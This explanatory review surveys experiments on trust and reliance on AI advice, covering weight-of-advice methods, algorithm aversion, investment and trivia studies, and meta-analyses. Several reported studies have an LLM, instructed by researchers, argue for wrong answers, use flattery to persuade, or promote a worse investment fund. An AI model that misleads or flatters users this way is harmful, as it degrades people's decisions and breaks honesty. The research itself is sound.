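# Trust and reliance on AI advice: what experiments show about how the role given to AI shapes human opinion

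## Trust, reliance and how experiments measure them

People now ask AI systems for advice on symptoms, savings, legal trouble and family quarrels, often through a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Chatbots of this kind are conversational programs built on large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Psychologists have studied for decades how people take advice from one another, and more recently researchers have put an AI in the adviser's place. Their experiments bear on whether people treat AI advice as the output of a tool, like the reading on a thermometer, as advice from another agent with knowledge and motives, or as something else.

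Tiffany Davis, who takes injections for weight loss, asks ChatGPT about symptoms, usually before she books a medical appointment. "It'll let me know if something's serious or not," she told Swenson and Sanders (2026) in *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*. She trusts ChatGPT if she feels or says that she is willing to depend on it, and she relies on it if her decision about seeing a doctor in fact follows its advice. She might think poorly of the chatbot and still stay at home on its advice because it is free and answers at midnight, or think highly of it and call the doctor against its advice.

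Surveys mostly measure trust. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a poll of more than 5,500 US adults from late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days, 33 percent trusted it, 34 percent distrusted it and the rest neither trusted nor distrusted it. Only 4 percent strongly trusted its accuracy, yet 14 percent had skipped a visit to a doctor or other provider because of the AI's answers. The 14 percent could all be among the 33 percent who trusted the AI, so these figures do not prove that people rely on advice they do not trust.

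Better evidence comes from studies that measure trust and reliance in the same people. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' trust in the system and their tendency to follow its verdicts, so trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in reliance. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found a sharper contrast in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Undergraduates discussed reasoning questions with an AI adviser and were told the right answer after each conversation. For some participants, the adviser argued for the wrong answer four times in a row. At the end, these participants rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, yet they had adopted its answer to the fifth question 61 percent of the time. Because the rating came last,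 some of the distrust may have developed after they had followed the advice, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

People's trust in a system can be higher or lower than their reliance on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person may have to rely on a system she trusts little, and may also trust a system highly because it agrees with her, without ever assessing its advice. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a measure of reliance.

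### The judge-adviser task

Real cases rarely show how much advice changed a decision. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they don't know exactly what the chatbot wrote. They also don't know what he would have done without it, because he had already decided to experiment on himself.

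The judge-adviser task lets researchers compare a person's answers before and after seeing advice. A participant, the "judge", first answers a question, such as how far apart two cities are, and often states how confident she is. She then sees an adviser's answer and answers again. She may keep her first answer, take the adviser's or settle somewhere in between. The experimenter chooses the advice and so knows how good it is. Many versions repeat the cycle over several questions, and some pay a bonus for accuracy or reveal the correct answer after each round.

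To find out what drives reliance, researchers randomly assign participants to groups and change one thing between them. They may keep the text of the advice the same and change the source label, which is what participants are told about who wrote it. Or they may change the role description, presenting the AI as a tool, an employee, a teammate or a companion. If the groups then differ in how far they follow the advice by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to that change.

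Psychologists developed this task for human advisers. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), studies with an AI adviser surged around 2020, and most used systems that output a single label, such as a predicted category. Jones and colleagues adapted the task to conversation. Their participants answered 30 two-choice questions on topics such as physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an LLM, for up to five minutes each, before answering again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for.

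The task is unrealistic in some ways. Davis asks ChatGPT because she has no answer of her own, but the judge must commit to an answer before seeing any advice, and may then be reluctant to change it. The judge also receives advice she did not ask for, about a question that will not matter to her after the experiment.

### Weight of advice

When answers are numbers, the usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

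weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a participant first answers 100, sees the advice 160 and finally answers 130. She has moved 30 of the 60 units between her first answer and the advice, so the weight is 30/60 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. Equivalently, the final answer is a weighted average of the advice, with weight w, and the first answer, with weight 1 − w.

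If judge and adviser are about equally good and make their errors independently, a weight near 0.5 is sensible, because averaging lets some of the errors cancel. Suppose the true value in the example is 140. The first answer is then off by 40 and the advice by 20, but their average is off by only 10. Most people give advice less weight than this. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) put the usual mean between 0.2 and 0.3, though other estimates run somewhat higher. Psychologists call the shortfall egocentric discounting. A low weight on AI advice doesn't by itself show distrust of machines, because people also discount advice from other people.

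A mean weight can also mislead because it combines people who respond to advice in different ways. Suppose half the participants in one group ignore the advice, 30 percent adopt it outright and 20 percent go halfway. The mean is 0.30 + (0.20 × 0.5) = 0.40. If 20 percent of another group ignore the advice and 80 percent go halfway, the mean is also 0.40, even though nobody in that group adopts the advice outright. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model the response in two stages. Participants first decline, adopt or compromise, each with some probability, and those who compromise then choose a weight between 0 and 1.

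Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied a model of this kind to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response, and full adoption was fairly rare. The mix varied widely between studies, and in some, people declined advice more often than they compromised. Separating these responses can change how we interpret a difference between groups. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* found that Chinese participants used advice more than German ones, and traced this to a greater preference for averaging their own judgment with the advice.

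The formula can't be used when the advice equals the first answer, because it would divide by zero. Researchers have to drop these cases, although agreement may well make a person more confident in an answer she doesn't change. When the advice is only close to the first answer, a small adjustment can look like very heavy reliance. For example, if the first answer is 100 and the advice is 102, a participant who ends on 104 scores 2. A participant who moves away from the advice scores below zero, but many researchers reset that score to zero, which makes rejecting the advice look the same as ignoring it.

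The distance between the advice and a person's first answer affects how much they use the advice, across the whole range of distances. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* concludes that this relation is more complex than earlier work had assumed. A fair comparison between an AI and a human adviser should therefore use advice at similar distances from the person's first answer.

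### Choices and opinions

When a decision is yes or no, such as whether to make an appointment, researchers count how often people switch to the adviser's answer, preferably counting only cases where the two disagreed at first. Otherwise, a participant who already shared most of the adviser's views would seem to follow its advice often.

Some people would switch answers without any advice because they were unsure. Jones and colleagues account for this with a chance baseline of (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's confidence in her first answer on a scale from 0 to 1. A participant with no confidence would switch half the time, and one who was certain would never switch. The participants who followed the adviser with the bad record had been unsure of their answers, and the average baseline in that experiment was 40 percent, so their 61 percent switch rate is a moderate effect. In a later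 experiment, the researchers chose questions that participants had answered correctly with about 95 percent confidence, where the baseline was under 3 percent. An AI that had been right four times before then argued for the wrong answer, and 67 percent of participants switched to that answer. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because they followed wrong advice when their own first answers were correct.

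In studies of opinion, or of right and wrong, experimenters often don't ask participants for an answer before giving them advice. They give one group advice in favour of an action and another group advice against it, then compare the groups' opinions. If 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second approve of the action, the advice has made a difference of 20 percentage points. Because participants haven't had to commit to a view beforehand, they have one less reason to resist the advice. But the difference does not show who changed their mind, and without a third group that receives no advice, it does not show whether both pieces of advice had an effect or only one.

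### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two seemingly contradictory findings shaped the field. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to forecast outcomes such as the later success of business-school students. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts. All of them then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. The model was more accurate, but participants who had seen it forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less willing to choose it than those who had not. The term "algorithm aversion" has since come to mean the tendency to prefer human advice to equally good advice from a machine, or to follow it more.

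Logg, Minson and Moore used the judge-adviser task in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Participants made estimates such as the weight of a person in a photograph and the chart position of a song. They all saw the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The weight of advice was higher among those who read that it came from an algorithm. This is algorithm appreciation, the tendency to prefer or follow machine advice more than equally good human advice.

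The two results are compatible. Only the 2015 participants saw the machine make mistakes. The studies also measured different outcomes, and choosing who will decide for you is a larger step than adjusting an estimate. Stated preferences may not predict behaviour, and Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, cite evidence that people who say they prefer human advice do not necessarily use it more.

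They also object that some earlier studies described the human and the machine unequally, in ways that favoured the human. In their own first experiment, 211 British adults chose between an algorithm and a human expert to handle an investment, and were told the expected profit and the user's degree of control for both. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average was 3.75, which is statistically indistinguishable from the midpoint of 4. The words "equally good" matter in the two definitions because participants who believe the machine is less accurate may prefer a human out of ordinary prudence.

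Meta-analyses pool many such experiments. To compare outcomes measured on different scales, they often use Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For example, if an algorithm label raises the mean weight of advice from 0.35 to 0.45, and individual weights have a standard deviation of 0.35 within each group, d is about 0.29.

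### The tool reading and the agent reading

People's aversion to algorithms or appreciation of them doesn't show what they take the AI to be. Someone may prefer an algorithm the way she would prefer a calculator or the way she would prefer a well-read friend. The tool reading is the hypothesis that people treat AI advice like an instrument's output, and the agent reading is the hypothesis that they treat it like advice from someone with competence, motives and values.

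Philosophers have made a similar distinction between relying on a thing and trusting a person. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), gives the example of Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had depended only on his regularity. For Baier, trust means depending on another's good will, which is why it can be betrayed. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, which keeps part of Baier's idea.

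Suppose ChatGPT tells Davis that a dangerous symptom is harmless. She will be disappointed, and perhaps angry with the company that sells ChatGPT, if she regards it as an instrument, but if she sees it as an agent she may feel that the chatbot itself has wronged her.

Baier uses "reliance" for an attitude, but in the experiments it means behaviour. A person can follow advice out of either trust or reliance in Baier's sense and get the same weight-of-advice score. Researchers therefore need other signs to tell the two attitudes apart, and five of these can be observed.

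| Observable mark | Tool reading predicts | Agent reading predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | Reliance rises and falls with observed accuracy | Accuracy counts, but so do reputation, effort and excuses |
| Perceived motives and values | No effect once accuracy is known | Less reliance on an adviser that seems self-interested or holds different values |
| Responsibility | Stays with the user, or goes to the maker | Moves partly to the AI |
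| Source label | "AI" in place of "human" changes reliance, upward for calculation and downward for matters of judgment | Little effect if the AI seems as able and well-meaning as the human |
| Social pressure | Disagreeing with the AI costs nothing | People give way partly to avoid friction or embarrassment |

None of the five is decisive. People check a human adviser's track record too, so sensitivity to accuracy is not by itself evidence that they treat AI as a tool. Comparing AI with human advisers is more informative. Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature in *Advice from artificial intelligence* and found that people tend to hold past mistakes against AI advisers more than against human ones. People treat a faulty gauge in roughly the same way, but the same pattern would appear if they expected more of a machine to begin with.

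Jones and colleagues also found that an AI adviser that had been right on all four earlier questions persuaded 90 percent of participants on the last one, compared with 55 percent for an AI that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that may be due to chance. The researchers had not told participants whether the adviser was human. Nearly everyone who talked to the AI recognised it, but those who talked to a person could only guess. The AI's messages were also about four times as long, so its style may explain the results as much as participants' beliefs about machines do.

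Another weakness of track records as a test is that people need feedback to learn them. When Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers, an AI that had been wrong on the first four questions persuaded 89 percent of participants on the fifth, compared with 90 percent for an AI that had been right on all four. People who don't respond to a bad record may therefore simply not have noticed it.

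Perceived motives are an imperfect test of whether people regard a chatbot as an instrument. Instruments such as thermometers have no motives, but a user may suspect the company behind a chatbot and still regard the chatbot as an instrument, much as a shopper suspects a bathroom scale sold by a diet firm. People are also poor judges of motive. The participants who met the always-wrong adviser thought it about equally likely that the adviser was mistaken and that someone had instructed it to mislead them, though the researchers had in fact instructed it to mislead them.

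Baines and colleagues note that in an advisory relationship the human usually carries ultimate responsibility for the decision. If a user who followed bad advice nevertheless feels less to blame, that gives some support to the agent reading. But the user may be blaming the company that made the system, just as drivers who blame faulty brakes mean the manufacturer. A questionnaire therefore has to ask about the system and the company separately, and even then the answer may be an excuse the user thought of only after things went wrong.

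A source label can change how much people rely on advice for reasons that fit either reading. Participants may follow "AI" advice less because they think a machine cannot judge the matter, or because they think this particular adviser is incompetent, as they might think of a particular person. If the label makes no difference, participants may regard the AI as equal to a human adviser, or they may have ignored the source and judged the text on its merits. Researchers also need to ask participants what they believed before the result of a label experiment can support either reading.

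Social pressure is perhaps the most distinctive of the five, since people rarely agree with a tool out of politeness. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, which is hard to explain if people treat the AI purely as a tool. However, this finding is a correlation, and people also give way to a persistent adviser because its arguments seem good. A cleaner test of social pressure would compare what participants tell the AI with what they answer in private.

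The evidence may well be mixed, even within one experiment. Jones and colleagues compared full conversations with a hint that only stated which answer was correct. With feedback, a good record raised reliance on the hint from 6 to 25 percent and reliance on the conversational adviser from 21 to 67 percent. In their preplanned test, the benefit of a good record did not differ reliably between the two formats, as one would expect if people were learning how far to believe a signal. Yet across all conditions, conversation persuaded 42 percent of participants and the hint only 17 percent, so something in the exchange mattered beyond the signal's reliability, possibly the arguments or the sense of dealing with somebody.

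Some people may see AI as neither a tool nor an agent. Karandeep Singh, a physician who oversees AI at a Californian health system, described chatbots to Swenson and Sanders as a better way to search the web. A user who shares his view relies on the people who wrote the pages, and the chatbot's role is closer to that of a librarian summarising them. In the same article, the president of the American Medical Association urges people to consider AI a tool, then calls it "an assistant but not an expert". People switch easily between the tool and agent readings in everyday language, and the same person may do so depending on the task, such as converting a dose into millilitres or getting a second opinion on her marriage.

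## The same advice labelled as AI or human, on factual and practical tasks

People might respond differently to AI advice and human advice because of what the AI writes or because of what they believe about the author. A source-label experiment separates these two causes by giving everyone the same recommendation, such as putting 70 of 100 tokens into a risky fund. Researchers tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that an AI produced it and the rest that a human adviser did.

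Experiments that vary only the label don't settle whether AI advice has more influence than human advice, because in everyday life the text changes along with the label. Suppose human-written advice gets a mean weight of 0.30 when labelled as human and 0.25 when labelled as AI, while AI-written advice gets 0.45 and 0.40. The AI label lowers the weight by 0.05 whoever wrote the text, but AI authorship raises it by 0.15. An experiment that varied only the label would show algorithm aversion, even though people would follow correctly labelled AI advice (0.40) more than correctly labelled human advice (0.30).

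Participants may also doubt the label. They may now suspect that a chatbot wrote a fluent paragraph attributed to a person, and in some experiments they would be right. If 30 percent of each group disregard the label, a true difference of 0.10 shrinks to 0.07 and becomes harder to detect. Researchers can ask participants afterwards who they think wrote the advice, but excluding those who doubted the label could leave groups that aren't comparable, because people who doubt a human label may differ from those who doubt an AI label.

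Most label experiments take place in one sitting, and the advice is often a fixed text or a single number. Participants cannot ask follow-up questions or learn over months whether the adviser is any good. Their responses therefore reflect what they already assume about AI and human advisers, and those assumptions may change with experience.

### Investment advice with real money

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, compared human and AI advisers in three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people. According to *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), the psychologists first asked participants whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose a human. Participants then studied investment options and made a provisional decision. Each received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or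 AI adviser and could change the amount invested. Participants could win or lose real money.

In all three experiments, participants gave about as much weight to the AI's recommendations as to the human's. In one experiment, participants who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser, but they were no less responsive to the AI's recommendations.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023) gives figures for two experiments with the same kind of task, which may well be two of the three. The first had 138 participants and 32 rounds of investing, and the second had 578 participants and 26 rounds. In the first, the mean weight of advice was 0.43. At that weight, a participant who planned to invest 40 tokens and saw a recommendation of 70 would on average have ended at about 53. The weight was higher than the 0.2 to 0.3 that Himmelstein and Budescu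 consider usual, but we can't tell whether it was too high, because Musso and Kappes did not test how good the recommendations were.

The preference for humans was weak. In the first experiment, the average answer was 56.78 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), reliably above the midpoint of 50. Participants who strongly preferred humans gave more weight to human advice, and those who strongly preferred AI gave more weight to AI advice. These opposite tendencies partly cancel in the overall average, so equal averages do not prove that each person treated the two sources equally. Antipov reports that even opponents of AI followed its advice about as much as human advice, but the earlier result is a reason for caution about that claim, at least for the most determined opponents.

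A small experiment can also miss a real difference. Suppose individual weights have a standard deviation of 0.35. With 138 people split evenly, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about ±0.12, so even a fairly large effect of the label could go unnoticed. With 1,250 people, it is about ±0.04. Averaging each person's decisions over many rounds makes the estimate more precise. Together, the three experiments are therefore evidence against a large effect of the label on this task, but they don't rule out a small one.

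A similar task gave a different result in a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics. Roberts asked 384 participants to make investment decisions for themselves or for someone else, with high or low stakes, and labelled the advice as AI or human. Participants gave more weight overall to advice labelled as human, but this difference appeared only when the advice was to invest less. They also followed advice more closely when it was to invest less than when it was to invest more. Neither the stakes nor the person they were deciding for changed the weight they gave to the AI's advice.

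Roberts had not predicted this last pattern, and differences between subgroups often turn out to be due to chance. If the pattern is real, it could explain why experiments disagree, because the effect of the label would depend on how often the adviser urged caution. It would also be hard to explain if people simply treated AI as a tool. They may take a person's warning as a sign of experience or concern, but a program's as the result of a cautious setting.

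*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) is a more realistic test because it studied bank customers deciding about their own savings. In collaboration with the study, a large European savings bank gave customers investment advice produced either by an AI alone or by an AI and a human adviser together. Customers followed the joint advice more, especially on riskier investments. The advice could differ in content as well as source, so the study can't isolate the effect of the label. Still, it suggests that the near-equality in Musso and Kappes's game may not carry over to a bank, where customers know the institution and may want someone to be accountable for the result.

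### Confidence after a disagreement

*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports an experiment with 440 people, published in the journal *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. Participants became less confident in their own judgments when a recommendation presented as coming from AI conflicted with those judgments. Confidence fell further among participants who rejected the advice than among those who accepted it.

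Advice can therefore affect people even when their weight of advice is 0. Participants who kept their first answer in this experiment were less confident afterwards, and outside the laboratory they might give way the next time or seek another opinion. One plausible reason is that people who reject advice are left with an unresolved disagreement, while those who accept it end up agreeing with their adviser. The same would happen with a competent human adviser, so the drop in confidence alone does not favour the tool reading or the agent reading.

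The comparison between participants who accepted the advice and those who rejected it is also weaker than one between randomly assigned groups, because participants chose whether to accept it. Those who rejected the advice may have been more confident at the start, so their confidence had more room to fall.

### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

Over-reliance is hard to study because following good advice is usually sensible. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, avoided this problem by choosing questions that their AI nearly always answered wrongly. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, because the online text that language models are trained on seldom mentions them. Participants received six questions and could decline any of them by writing "I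 don't know" or leaving a blank. Some could consult the AI on each question, and the rest had no adviser.

In the first experiment, with 314 people, participants without AI declined 36 percent of the questions and those with AI declined 6 percent. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new participants, using wrong answers the same model had given earlier. Participants without AI then declined 44 percent of the questions, and those with AI declined 3 percent.

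Three further experiments, with a total of 2,508 people, tested whether money would make participants more careful. Half of the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Participants in the fourth and fifth experiments saw a reminder of these terms with every question, and those in the fifth also saw the AI's answer automatically. The table gives the percentage of questions that participants declined and the percentage they answered correctly.

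| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Third | Yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| Fourth | No | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| Fourth | Yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| Fifth | No | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| Fifth | Yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

With no money at stake, participants with AI answered 9.2 percent of questions correctly across the three experiments, compared with 27.5 percent for participants without it. The group with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the AI must have displaced answers that people would otherwise have got right, which is over-reliance in the strict sense, at least on those questions.

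A correct answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so answering made money on average only if the probability of being correct was above one half. When money was at stake in the fourth experiment, participants without AI answered 27 percent of questions correctly and 32 percent wrongly, losing an average of half a cent per question. Participants with AI answered 16 percent correctly and 76 percent wrongly, losing an average of 6 cents per question, or 36 cents over the six questions.

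In the fourth experiment, participants asked for the AI's answer on 4.5 of the six questions when they could lose money, compared with 5.3 when they could not. The researchers had expected access to AI to weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but none of the three experiments showed this. In the fourth, money led people to decline somewhat more often both with and without AI. In the fifth, it clearly did so only among those who saw the AI's answers, and in the third, its effect was too small to distinguish from chance in either group.

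Only the third experiment measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Among participants with neither AI nor money at stake, average confidence was 29.6, close to the 28 percent of questions they answered correctly. With AI, average confidence was 75.9, and participants answered 10 percent correctly. Asking about confidence may have encouraged guessing, since people without AI declined fewer questions in this experiment than in any other, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

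AI advice raised confidence here but lowered it in the *Decision Support Systems* experiment. Participants in that experiment had already made a judgment, which the AI could contradict. Many people asked about the turtle in *Momo* probably had no answer in mind until the AI supplied one. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that advice would normally make a person less confident if it conflicted with her tentative belief. But they did not ask for an answer before giving the advice, so nobody knows how often the two conflicted.

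For the same reason, their comparison with ordinary advice-taking is loose. They contrast their participants with people in earlier studies, who moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's answer but had first committed to an answer of their own.

None of the five experiments included advice from a human, so they cannot show how much of the effect came from receiving advice and how much from the label "AI". A wrong answer from a friend or on a printed sheet might also have stopped people from saying "I don't know". The experiments are still strong evidence of how a ready answer affects people who are unsure.

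It is also unclear how unreasonable the participants were. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether delegating is sensible depends on what a person knows at the time, and participants could not have known that the researchers had chosen questions to make the AI fail. The researchers also tried three more capable models, including GPT-5.5. All three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so someone used to such models could reasonably have expected the AI to help.

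Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, compared bad advice from an AI with bad advice from people. Participants chose between two index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive also moved choices towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less. The chatbot and the humans chose their own words, so the difference may come from their arguments and have little to do with the label. The chatbot's influence was no smaller when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest, although people who treated it as an agent with motives should have become more wary.

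Wrong advice has much less effect in some settings. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public identified aircraft with the help of a printed guide and an automated decision aid. They followed incorrect advice in 9 percent of trials. They could check the advice against the guide, while people answering the film questions had only their memories and the AI. Participants rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, as did cadets at West Point, the US military academy. This comparison depends partly on how often the aid was right, because a mostly accurate aid gives people more correct advice to reject.

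### The gap between preference and behaviour

The investors said they preferred a human adviser but followed the AI about as much. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) reports a donation experiment in which participants instead rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but neither AI nor human advice changed what they gave. The experiment therefore cannot show which source people would follow more when advice does affect their decision.

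The simplest explanation is that people give up no money or convenience by stating a preference. *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (Verdickt, 2024) describes research in which about 3,600 Americans imagined receiving stock-market advice and preferred human expertise. Their answers may express a general attitude to AI and reveal little about what they would do with a particular recommendation. The average of 56.78 in the earlier investment experiment also suggests that many people's preferences were weak, although people with strong preferences acted on them. Researchers could test how much the preference matters to participants by charging for it, for example by letting them give up 5 percent of their winnings to avoid an AI adviser.

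The survey question and the investment task also call for different comparisons. Participants compare two advisers when they state a preference, but in the task they compare one adviser's recommendation with their own plan. Similarly, a patient may prefer her own doctor and still take the medicine that a stand-in prescribes. Musso and Kappes make a similar point in their earlier work, and found that people's stated intention to take advice from a source predicted reliance better than their preference between sources did. So what people say can predict what they do if the question is about the situation they will face. According to Antipov, the psychologists now suggest that people dislike AI for reasons that have little bearing on how they judge specific advice. For instance, someone who worries about AI's effect on employment may still find its recommendation convincing.

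Anchoring could produce equal reliance even if people never judged the adviser. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even when they know it is arbitrary. A recommendation of 70 might then pull a plan of 40 upward whether it came from an AI, a human or a random draw. Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because it would not make people with strong preferences give more weight to the source they prefer. It also doesn't easily explain the film experiments, where the answers were colours, animals and hairstyles. But it could account for part of the 0.43. Researchers could measure that part by showing a third group a number that the group knew was drawn at random. If this group gave the number a weight of 0.15, the advice itself would explain the remaining 0.28.

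Another possibility is that most people don't care where advice comes from once they have a concrete recommendation. The investment experiments can't show whether these people consider the AI equal to a human adviser or ignore who is advising them, and participants could not reply to the adviser.

The label makes a difference when participants can reply. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade, and many explained that it could not really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in arguing with it. This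 view of AI is close to the tool reading, yet it made the AI more influential, apparently because people who did not argue also did not rehearse their own reasons.

Distrust may matter most before any advice appears. In the investment experiments, it predicted which adviser people wanted, but they were then assigned one at random. Experiments by Shaw and Nave have linked trust to reliance itself. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, reports that people tended to adopt an AI's answers without critical thought, especially if they had high trust in AI. Participants could choose whether to consult the AI, so the link may arise partly because those who trusted it asked more often. If distrust works mainly by keeping people from asking, it offers little protection against search summaries and other advice they didn't request. When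 Marcoccia and colleagues displayed the AI's answers automatically, with no money at stake, participants declined to answer 1 percent of the questions, about the same as the 2 percent among those who had to ask for the AI's answers.

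## What meta-analyses find about preferring humans or AI

A single experiment tests one AI on one task with one group of people, and its result may depend on any of the three. Pooling many experiments gives a more precise average and lets researchers look for moderators, which are conditions that make an effect grow, shrink or reverse. Evidence about moderators is weaker than evidence from the experiments themselves, because researchers didn't randomly assign the experiments to tasks, countries or years. If studies of robots find more aversion than studies of software, the cause may be the robots or the tasks they were given.

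These meta-analyses are limited by the age and artificiality of the studies they pool. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled articles dated from 2000 to 2022, so their results largely predate chatbots such as ChatGPT. Of the 287 effect sizes that Li, Lai and Wang (2025) pooled in *From Tools to Agents*, 280 come from hypothetical scenarios and only 7 from real-world settings. The outcomes also vary, from ratings of trust to actual choices, and many of the studies do not concern advice. Some, for example, compare human and automated job interviews, or news stories by journalists and by machines.

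### Capability and personal treatment

Qin and colleagues propose a "capability–personalization framework", in which people prefer AI to a human only if they think it is more capable and see no need for personal treatment. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives examples. People tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales, where it seems more capable and nobody needs individual attention. They resist it for diagnosing skin cancer, even though it performs at least as well as people, because they want someone to consider their own case.

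The researchers tested the framework on 442 effect sizes from 163 studies, which had 82,078 participants and covered 93 decision contexts. Coders rated each context for AI's capability and the need for personal treatment. Where AI seemed more capable and personal treatment unnecessary, people preferred AI, with a d of 0.27 (95 percent interval 0.17 to 0.37). In all other contexts they preferred humans, with a d of −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37). These values mean that if one person rates an AI and another rates a human, the AI gets the higher rating about 58 percent of the time in the first case and 36 percent in the second.

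As a further check, Qin and colleagues split the contexts at the median ratings. The table's last column gives the range that should contain the true effect in about 80 percent of new studies of each kind.

| AI's capability | Need for personal treatment | Average d | 80 percent prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.66 |
| High | High | −0.36 | −0.88 to 0.15 |
| Low | High | −0.40 | −1.15 to 0.35 |
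| Low | Low | −0.70 | −1.87 to 0.46 |

The averages fit the framework, but the intervals are wide. Even where conditions favour AI, a new study could easily find aversion, so the two questions leave much unexplained. Oddly, aversion was strongest where AI seemed less capable but personal treatment mattered little. This may depend on where the researchers drew the dividing lines or on a few extreme results. In another analysis, which grouped the contexts differently and left out eight outliers, the average for this combination was −0.47, close to the −0.43 and −0.36 of the other two groups that showed aversion.

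Capability and personal treatment predicted preferences better than how analytical or emotional the context was. The researchers had 13 coders rate each context on both qualities, and no combination that included either rating reliably predicted a preference for AI. People may therefore object less to a machine handling an emotional matter than to one treating them as a standard case. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, said in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people see AI as impersonal and rote. That is close to the tool reading, because a tool applies the same procedure to everyone.

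The main weakness is that the analysis uses coders' ratings in place of participants' own beliefs. A recruiter may consider résumé screening impersonal while an applicant considers it very personal, but the analysis gives each context only one rating. An experiment could test the framework more directly by giving everyone the same AI medical advice and telling a random half that the AI had considered their individual history.

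### Differences between countries

Qin and colleagues also found that appreciation was stronger in studies done in countries with low unemployment. Lu's explanation is that people who worry about losing their jobs to AI are less likely to embrace it. Aversion was stronger in studies done in countries where more adults have higher education and more people use the internet.

The researchers compared national averages, so their results don't show that educated people are more averse to AI than less educated people in the same country. Studies in different countries may also have used different tasks. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was higher in the US, Canada and the UK than elsewhere (a difference of d = 0.19), even though all three have high levels of education and internet use. Experiments that give people in several countries the same task are a better test of national differences.

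Appreciation of AI was also stronger for physical robots than for software, and for attitudes than for behaviour. It was stronger when separate groups judged the AI and the human than when the same people judged both. Qin and colleagues also tested national income, publication year, study quality and the share of women in the sample, but do not highlight these as moderators.

### Context, date and realism

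*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a meta-analysis of consumer research, also found mild aversion to AI on average (d = −0.21). It pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants over two decades. Valenzuela says in an Esade article of the same title that responses were most negative in high-stakes domains such as transport, law and social welfare, and least negative in business operations and management.

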